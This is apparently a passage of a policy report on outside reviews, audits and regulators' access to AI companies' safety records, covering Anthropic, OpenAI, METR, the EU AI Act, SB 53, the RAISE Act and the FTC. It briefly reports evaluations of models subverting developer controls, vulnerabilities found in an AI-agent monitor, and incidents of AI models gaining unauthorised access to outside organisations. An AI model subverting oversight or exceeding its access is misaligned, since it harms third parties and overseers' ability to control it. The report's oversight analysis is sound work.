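The second condition will probably hold too. If Anthropic bases its next report on the kind of evidence it recently removed from METR's work, readers of the public version will struggle to judge the conclusion. The trustees could then declare the report significantly redacted even if the executives disagreed. They could also ask for a review whether or not a model is highly capable.

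The policy also makes a broader promise in its table of planned protections. For automated research, the column listing what Anthropic will do includes Risk Reports reviewed by at least one expert and disinterested outside party, with no mention of redactions. However, a footnote describes that column as a summary of commitments made elsewhere, so Anthropic could reasonably reply that both conditions still apply. Having the next report reviewed in any case would be simpler.

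The same table lists other protections for this threshold, including the "eyes on everything" logs, so the next Risk Report should give their status. A reviewer should ask whether the logs exist and which activities they miss.

The statement does not trigger a review of the August report, which Anthropic published before reaching its conclusion. It also does not extend the review duty to the shorter analyses that Anthropic publishes between Risk Reports. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model in December, the public could get an analysis of it that no outsider has reviewed.

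### The yearly check on procedure

Anthropic has separately committed to compliance audits. About once a year, it will commission a third party to assess whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The reviewer does not judge whether the company's decisions were sound.

It is unclear whether anyone has completed such a review, and if so, who did it and what they found. The policy does not name a reviewer, specify which records the reviewer may open or require Anthropic to publish the result. Anthropic could therefore have kept its promise without the public knowing. METR's reviews do not substitute for this one, because they assess Anthropic's arguments about risk. The shortcomings listed in October 2024 came from Anthropic's own account of its first year under the policy.

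This auditor would need more of the decision records than any other outsider. To check one Risk Report, she would need the staff's comments, the approval by the chief executive and the RSO, and evidence of when the board and trustees received the papers. She would also need the files on suspected breaches, including those management dismissed, and would have to work out which version of the policy applied to each decision.

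Most of these documents contain no technical secrets, and the auditor could read a sign-off without learning how Anthropic trains its models. So the company should find it much easier to publish the result of a compliance audit than the evidence behind a risk assessment. Even a single page listing the commitments checked, the files opened and the failures found would be valuable.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

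The most revealing outside work so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speedup was due to AI.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked on the estimate from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR conducted about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

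The scores included models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that METR also learned when each model became available to most employees. This record is valuable because an unreleased model may already be helping to build its successor while the public still thinks the previous model is the company's best. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models, so it mainly examined records, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

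Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The benchmark evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

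That interval makes the result look more certain than it is because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would make the recent rise look steeper. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

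METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration but stressed that this was uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's staff had said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR gave this little weight. An engineer who can set up ten experiments in a day still has to wait for the results, and all ten may fail.

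### The private and public versions of the August report

METR also had the private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report, so it could compare what the company believed with what it had told the public. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2.

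METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

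Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate, so it was not false. But the policy's threshold applies at doubling, and Anthropic gave a definite answer in public while expressing doubt in private. The difference mattered to readers and also for the company's duties, because if Anthropic had concluded in August that it had met the threshold, a review of its August report might have been mandatory.

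This is a good argument for giving reviewers both versions of a report. Someone with only the public text would have had no reason to question the sentence. At least 200 employees should have had the full report under Anthropic's policy, but it is not publicly known whether any of them objected.

### The evidence METR could not publish

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the hidden material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

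Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder whom Brinsa describes as the current Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions on social media. He acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to speed up.

The reason is plausible. If the danger is that AI progress is becoming too fast, publishing instructions for speeding it up could make the danger worse. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's business, and an outsider cannot tell which passages the company removed for which reason. METR wrote that readers now have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

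METR admits that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had checked that person's work. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships there, but its list of minimum conditions does not mention job offers. It should mention them, because evaluators and AI companies often want to hire the same people.

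In addition to the redactions, Anthropic dropped one of METR's planned checks, which would have looked at how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. It did so midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion. The figure would have been useful because companies often boast about their safety research. METR could at least tell the public that the check had been dropped.

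Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated October 15, announced that the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". It also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), describes a team of six with company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. According to the headline, Anthropic has no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis.

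Dropping the veto is an improvement, but these terms do not determine how much the public will learn. Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, which it could have vetoed, but it removed most of the key evidence from the November assessment. This is probably because the October reviewers saw only a Risk Report, while the November team saw much more sensitive data. Greater access may well lead to more redactions. Anthropic could reduce the harm from redactions by giving its trustees the complete findings and setting a date to reconsider each one, since a secret about training methods may be worth little after a year or two.

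### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI used to keep tighter control over what outside testers could publish. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from contracts that required testers to get written approval before publishing. The contracts also made results from unreleased models and the terms of the agreement confidential, so testers could not disclose the restrictions on their work without OpenAI's consent.

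OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, 2026, announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The four organisations have different jobs and will see different records.

Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will assess four claims, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026): that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, they will see selected models, training data, test results, records of changes to training, and behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged.

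METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and will set its own priorities within agreed limits. It can sample versions of the model from different stages of the run and read the monitoring records. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another test of the monitors. Bot Mutiny reports that in an earlier three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected production, but METR has not verified this. Contracts should let assessors return to check repairs. Otherwise, the published record will contain only the company's assurance that it made them.

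Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work could still make the models safer, but it is a weaker check on OpenAI's decisions than the other pilots.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will assess OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the terms. For six weeks from early December, its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. They can also read the models' unedited reasoning, selected internal evaluations, many transcripts and safety-case documentation. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends.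 Transluce can request more access and will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

The safety-case documentation is the closest any of these pilots comes to the decision records. If it includes the dissent report and the training team's reply, which OpenAI's guidelines call for, Transluce could check whether the team dealt with the objections properly. Transluce does not say whether it will get those parts, or records of any vetoes and approvals by senior leaders.

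The table compares the terms of METR's work at Anthropic with those of the two OpenAI pilots whose public terms are most detailed. "Not assessed" again means there is no finding either way.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Eleven weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| Main records | Benchmark scores, training compute, headcount, AI use, private Risk Report | Training data, test results, training changes, flagged behaviour | Selected evaluations, transcripts, safety-case documentation |
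| Redaction | Anthropic could remove any non-public information | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information; no published results on internal-only models |
| Can disclose the effect of redactions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What employees say | About 15 interviews | Publishable only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | Not assessed |
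| Route to the board | Not assessed | Not assessed | Can take disputes to the SSC; SSC gets the unredacted findings |

Transluce's access to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the best term in the table. Its staff should first raise a dispute with their contact at OpenAI, and can then take it to executives and the committee. If that fails, they can approach the committee directly. The committee also receives the complete findings and can delay a release. Since Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, the committee may be the only body outside management that learns about problems in them. OpenAI's announcement covers dispute resolution for the pilots in general, so the other assessors may have similar access.

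### What assessors may learn from employees

The attestation rule for Apollo Research matters because the most useful information often comes up in conversation. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week in October, for example, Apollo can publish this only if it finds the gap in the logs or OpenAI formally attests that the statement is correct. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

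The rule is sensible because employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours. Attestation also gives the public a stronger statement than an anonymous quotation, because the company has committed itself to it. But the rule makes the written record much more important, because the engineer's account stays private if OpenAI has not kept the logs and will not attest.

The limits on conversation are more worrying. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI has approved certain employees in advance to talk to Apollo. If anyone else contacts the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who thinks her managers are hiding something would therefore have to reveal herself to the company first. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the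 four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

On September 12, after Anthropic pledged to let in outside evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access" too. Mowshowitz and the researchers NPR interviewed compare the pilots with that promise. Mowshowitz is glad that the pilots exist, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but thinks they fall short of the promise. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

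OpenAI replied to NPR that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that there is a process for getting statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, wrote that assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

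Both sides can be right, because deep access to a few systems is still not the same as an employee's access. The best evidence is that Transluce describes its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's, even though it has a strong interest in staying on good terms with OpenAI. OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise by late November, but it may still do so, as Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

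Some assessors need less access than employees have. Transluce, for example, can judge a deception test without reading unrelated internal messages. But an assessor who wants to know why leadership approved a model would need the discussion around the decision, and the published terms of these pilots do not clearly provide access to it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Rules about talking to assessors had become a sensitive subject a month before the pilots began. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information.

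The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI maintains that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

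Without the investigation's findings and the messages to METR, an outsider cannot tell which account is closer to the truth. The researchers may have shared something they should have protected, even if for good reasons. OpenAI may also have enforced its rules more harshly because the information was embarrassing. METR agreed to work with OpenAI again a month later.

Whoever is right, other employees now have a reason to be careful, and some may tell assessors as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this problem by telling staff in writing what they may discuss with each assessor, and by promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits in good faith. The written rule should also name someone who can quickly resolve doubtful cases, ideally from outside the employee's line of management.

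### The White House accord

Pressure for outside checks has also come from the US government. On September 29, 2026, President Trump announced that leading AI companies had signed a voluntary agreement on standards. He called it "morally binding" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it would involve internal risk reviews and external auditors. The full details were not available that day.

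The accord at first had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House published some on December 3, after its AI task force met the six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By December 31, 2026, each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

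Neither these commitments nor the published descriptions of the accord mention a right for auditors to see internal records. Unless the accord's full text goes further, an auditor can see only the files that its contract allows. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring a respected firm and showing it only a slide presentation. The auditor also has no deadline for finishing, and the pledges remain voluntary.

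The word "auditor" can also cause confusion. Anthropic describes the accord as a pledge to work with independent "auditors or evaluators", and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents its pilots as fulfilling that pledge, which he finds plausible. But none of the four assessors seems to be responsible for checking whether OpenAI followed the Preparedness Framework. If the company counts them as its auditors, the accord may produce useful research on its models without anyone checking whether the SAG reviewed those models or whether leadership followed the SAG's advice.

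The contracts that companies sign this month will therefore matter more than the accord. A good contract would entitle the auditor to the sign-offs, recommendations, dissent and breach reports for a given period, and let her choose some decisions to examine in full. It would also let her report directly to the independent directors and tell the public if the company refused her a file. None of these terms requires the company to publish a trade secret.

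The January board meeting is another chance to look at the records, although companies only have to aim to hold it. At OpenAI, the SSC is the obvious body to do so. Transluce's six weeks should end in mid-January, so the committee might have at least some of Transluce's findings by then. It could also ask for the SAG's advice on Astra and leadership's response, and compare them with the framework that applied in September.

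## What regulators may demand and how long records must be kept

Regulators can demand some files without the company's consent, whereas an auditor can open only the files her contract allows. The European Union has the broadest powers over safety records and began using them in August 2026. California relies mainly on summaries that companies send or publish, and New York will do much the same from January 1, 2027. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has used its general powers to demand documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, though it has no special powers over AI.

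Most of these authorities could probably obtain a safety group's advice against a release if they knew the advice existed and the company had kept it. The company may not have kept it, because the laws' five- and ten-year retention periods do not clearly cover such advice.

### What signatories of the EU Code must write and send

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. They must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A company can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that it complies. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant companies have signed it. Meta publicly refused to sign in July 2025.

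The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), drafted for the Commission, requires two main documents. One is a framework that describes how the company assesses risk, how much risk it accepts and who is responsible. The company must finish the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model. Within five business days of finishing it, the company must give an unredacted copy to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

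Regulators may have more complete versions of developers' frameworks than the public does. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the "publicly available summary" of its EU framework, so the full document could include clauses missing from the summary, such as a retention period for sign-offs.

In the other document, the Model Report, the company must explain why it considers a model's risks acceptable, what foreseeable conditions would change that judgment, and how it decided to go ahead. The report also covers the safeguards and their limits, any available reports by outside evaluators, and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

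The company must give the AI Office the Model Report by the day of release, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, but the company must promptly send an interim version that includes its reasons for going ahead. This is much better access than Anthropic's outside reviewers get, since they normally see a Risk Report only after executives have approved it.

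The six-monthly updates in OpenAI's framework, and the exceptions to them, come from the Code. But OpenAI's exception for unchanged models is wider, because it applies if capabilities have not "materially" changed, while the Code's applies only if they have not changed at all. The AI Office should hold OpenAI to the Code's wording, since people can easily dispute what is material.

In its yearly framework assessment, a signatory must record every instance in which it did not follow its framework, and why. The Code does not require the signatory to send this assessment to the AI Office, so the Office would have to ask for it.

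Serious incidents have much shorter deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving it. Samwald and colleagues warn that relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company notices an incident, so companies must track it beforehand.

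### Who is responsible, and how long the files must last

The Code requires signatories to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving the overseers assurance that it is adequate. A company automatically meets this requirement if, among other things, it assigns oversight to a board committee or another independent body, and monitoring to an executive who does not run research or products. This allocation can help anyone looking for a record work out who should have it.

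Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, evaluations, safety measures and integration into larger systems for at least ten years after release. They must keep incident files for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later.

The ten-year rule refers only to "documentation". Decision records come under the next paragraph, which says a signatory must "keep track of" its processes, measures and key decisions on risk so that it can show the AI Office, on request, that it followed the Code. The signatory does not need to keep this information in one place and may compile it when asked.

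A regulator could reasonably argue that the ten-year retention rule covers everything in the measure, because a duty to produce evidence on request is of little use if the company may delete the evidence first. A company could reply that the drafters placed the rule after the list of technical descriptions and did not repeat it for decisions. The regulator's reading fits the Code's purpose better, and the Code calls for interpretation in light of its purpose. The AI Office could remove the doubt with a sentence of guidance.

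Even a clear ten-year rule might not preserve the original documents. A company could record the date and outcome of a decision in a spreadsheet, not keep the memo with the arguments against the decision, and still claim to have complied.

### What the AI Office can demand from any provider

The powers in the Act apply whether or not a company has signed the Code. Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents a provider must draw up under the Act, as well as "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance (as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024). The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline.

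If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the source code. It can also order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fines also apply to companies that ignore a request or give incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, so a company that withheld a requested memo could face a large fine even if its model was safe.

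A company that has not signed must still document how it trained and tested its models and show by other adequate means that it meets its duties. But it has not promised to send a Model Report by release day or to keep track of key decisions. If the AI Office asked to see the advice of the company's safety group, the company might truthfully answer that it had kept no record of it. That would look bad, but the lack of a record might not break a specific rule.

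Signing the Code does not settle whether a signatory complies with the Act either. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, although CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes signatories as enjoying a presumption of compliance.

The public is unlikely to see what the AI Office receives. Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Anyone can request a document from the Commission under the EU's general transparency law, but the Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation. It would probably refuse a request for a Model Report.

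Employees can report to the AI Office through its secure whistleblower tool, and the Office promises to treat reports confidentially, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the Act, although it is uncertain how much it would help an engineer employed in San Francisco. The Code mentions not retaliating against people who inform the authorities about systemic risks only as one example of a healthy risk culture, and it would be better to make this a plain duty.

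### How the EU has used its powers

The powers took effect on August 2, 2026. The Commission had described informal "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as its first choice, but it soon sent formal requests. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first ones to August 24. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their extra duties. More than 30 companies received requests, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*.

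The AI Office has since sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about two incidents, OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

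Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by December 6 the Commission was assessing the replies, and that formal investigations could open before the end of the month.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. They probably disagree because the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI's models were being tested. But signatories of the Code have agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. If the Act is read narrowly, the AI Office will have strong powers over records of releases but weak ones over records of training and internal use, where some of the most serious incidents have occurred.

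The AI Office may also lack the people to read what it receives. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the policy organisation Pour Demain judged the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A small team that receives unredacted reports from every major developer will have to rely heavily on the companies' own summaries.

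### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The law does not cover models trained with less computation, regardless of their capabilities.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When it releases a model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risks from using models inside the company, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

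The developer writes those summaries, and SB 53 does not give the emergency office a right to see the full assessment behind them. California's attorney general can issue investigative subpoenas under other state law, so a company could not safely assume the files will stay private, but the attorney general would first need a reason to investigate.

Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe each redaction and justify it as far as they can, and PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* notes that they must keep the unredacted records for five years. This duty covers only passages that a company removed from a published document, not a memo that was never part of one. The law does not specify when the five years begin.

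SB 53 exempts the internal-use summaries, incident reports and employee reports from public-records requests, and the emergency office must restrict access to the summaries to staff who need them. The state may pass incident reports and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The clause allowing this does not mention the summaries. From January 2027, the emergency office must publish an anonymised annual report on incidents.

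Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for these companies.

The law may affect decision records most by requiring large developers to comply with their own published frameworks. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework as the one that applies under the California law, so the attorney general can probably enforce the company's promise there to document why it accepts a model's risks. The attorney general probably cannot enforce the promises in OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, such as documenting the Safety Advisory Group's (SAG's) reasoning, although the newer framework refers readers to the older one for details of who decides. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework, so a breach of its Responsible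 Scaling Policy would not automatically break California law.

### California's protection for employees

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of a safety advisory group should qualify, but a product engineer who happens to see one of the group's documents may not, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

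A protected employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. The company may not punish the employee for reporting or use a contract to prevent it. These provisions do not cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR.

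Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share the reports and the company's responses each quarter with officers and directors, except those a report accuses. This adds to what directors see under the companies' own rules. OpenAI's published framework doesn't provide for regular reports to the board on complaints, so the quarterly requirement adds them.

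### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments on March 27, 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments bring the Act closer to California's law and give New York's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules.

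The version that legislators passed in June 2025 had much stronger rules on records. A developer would have had to keep an unredacted copy of its safety protocol for as long as it deployed the model, plus five years. It would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and keep those records for the same period. The attorney general and the state's homeland security division could have demanded the protocol with only the redactions that federal law required.

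Those duties do not seem to have survived. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that Hochul had threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. The compromise replaced much of the bill with language similar to California's. The final Act appears to follow California on published frameworks, redactions and the five-year rule for unredacted text. The detailed test records are the biggest loss, because they would have let an expert later check a safety decision instead of only reading about it.

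The final Act kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which is much shorter than California's usual 15 days. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state, which mainly identifies the company and its owners. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The Act apparently adds no whistleblower protection, but New York's labour law already protects employees who report illegal conduct or a serious danger to the public.

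The new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules, so it could still restore some of what the legislature gave up (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It could start by requiring developers to keep the advice and sign-offs behind each release. This would cost little, although a company might challenge such a rule as going beyond the Act.

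### The Federal Trade Commission

On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency confirmed it wants information about possible consumer protection violations. The investigation began in the summer.

Each of the FTC's document demands to AI companies is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to an unnamed person familiar with them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Their exact wording is therefore uncertain. On October 26 the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and an FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is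 demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

The legal basis is the FTC's power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. The agency does not have to show that a company broke a safety law. It can compare what the company told customers with what its staff wrote privately, so it would ask for marketing materials and safety files together. If a company advertised a model as safe while its staff wrote in an internal report that the safeguards were inadequate, the two documents could be the main evidence in a deception case.

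A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw a demand. If the company refuses, the agency must ask a federal court to enforce the demand, which can take months. Documents that companies hand over under these demands are exempt from public-records requests, but the FTC can share them with Congress and other law enforcement agencies. It could also use them in a lawsuit, where some might become public.

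The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement of this kind. It can seek an order requiring the company to change its behaviour, and if the company violates that order, it can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models.

Consumer protection law sets no general retention period for safety records. But federal law makes it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to destroy records in order to obstruct a federal investigation. Anthropic and OpenAI should therefore already be keeping anything relevant to the FTC's questions. In 2026, this criminal law may protect decision records better than any of the AI laws. It offers much less protection when a developer has no reason to expect an investigation.

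In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which FTC chair Andrew Ferguson co-chairs, announced an industry-wide mandate to report and fix incidents immediately. This duty is less certain. Curi does not identify a statute behind it, so a company might be able to ignore it without a legal penalty, though it would probably face political trouble.

### The regimes side by side

"Silent" means that the legal text has no clause on the point.

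| Question | EU, Code signatory | EU, other provider | California | New York, from January 2027 | FTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must the company write? | Framework, Model Report, incident files, record of key decisions | Technical documentation and other proof of compliance | Framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries | Framework, transparency reports, disclosure statement | Silent |
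| What does the regulator get without asking? | Framework, Model Report, incident reports | Serious incident reports | Internal-use summaries, incident reports | Disclosure statement, incident reports | Nothing |
| What can it demand? | Any information needed to assess compliance; access to the model | The same | SB 53 silent; subpoenas under other state law | Depends partly on the new office's rules | Documents, written answers and testimony |
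| How long must records last? | 10 years for technical descriptions, 5 for incidents; unclear for decisions | No fixed period for decisions | 5 years for text redacted from publications | Apparently the same as California | No fixed period; no destruction to obstruct an investigation |
| What may the company redact? | In Model Reports, only what national security law requires | Silent | Trade secrets and security matters, in published documents | Apparently the same as California | Silent, but it can object to a demand |
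| Who else may see the records? | National authorities, under confidentiality rules | The same | Other public bodies, for incident and employee reports | Depends partly on the new office's rules | Congress, other law enforcement agencies |
| What is the maximum penalty? | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Usually an order first, then penalties for breaking it |

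### One overruled recommendation

Suppose an American company has signed the EU Code and has a safety group like OpenAI's SAG. On December 14, 2026, the group writes a three-page memo advising against releasing a new model, because the monitor meant to catch dangerous requests missed 12 of 100 test attacks. Two days later the chief executive replies "Noted, we are going ahead", and the company releases the model in the United States and Europe. This hypothetical leaves aside legal privilege, which could protect some of the documents if lawyers were involved.

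The European AI Office has the best chance of getting the three pages. The company must send it a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable and how the company decided to go ahead. It would be hard to explain this honestly without mentioning that the safety group disagreed. But the only influence the Code specifically requires the company to mention is that of outsiders, such as independent evaluators, so a careful lawyer might write only that leadership decided "after internal review".

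If the AI Office noticed the vague phrase, it could ask for the group's recommendation under Article 91 as information necessary to assess compliance. The company might argue that the recommendation was only advice and that the chief executive's reply was the key decision, but that argument should fail, because Article 91 is not limited to decisions and nobody can judge whether the company assessed the risk properly without seeing what its own experts concluded. A false answer would risk a fine of up to 3% of turnover. The bigger danger is that the company may already have deleted the pages and kept only a line in a spreadsheet.

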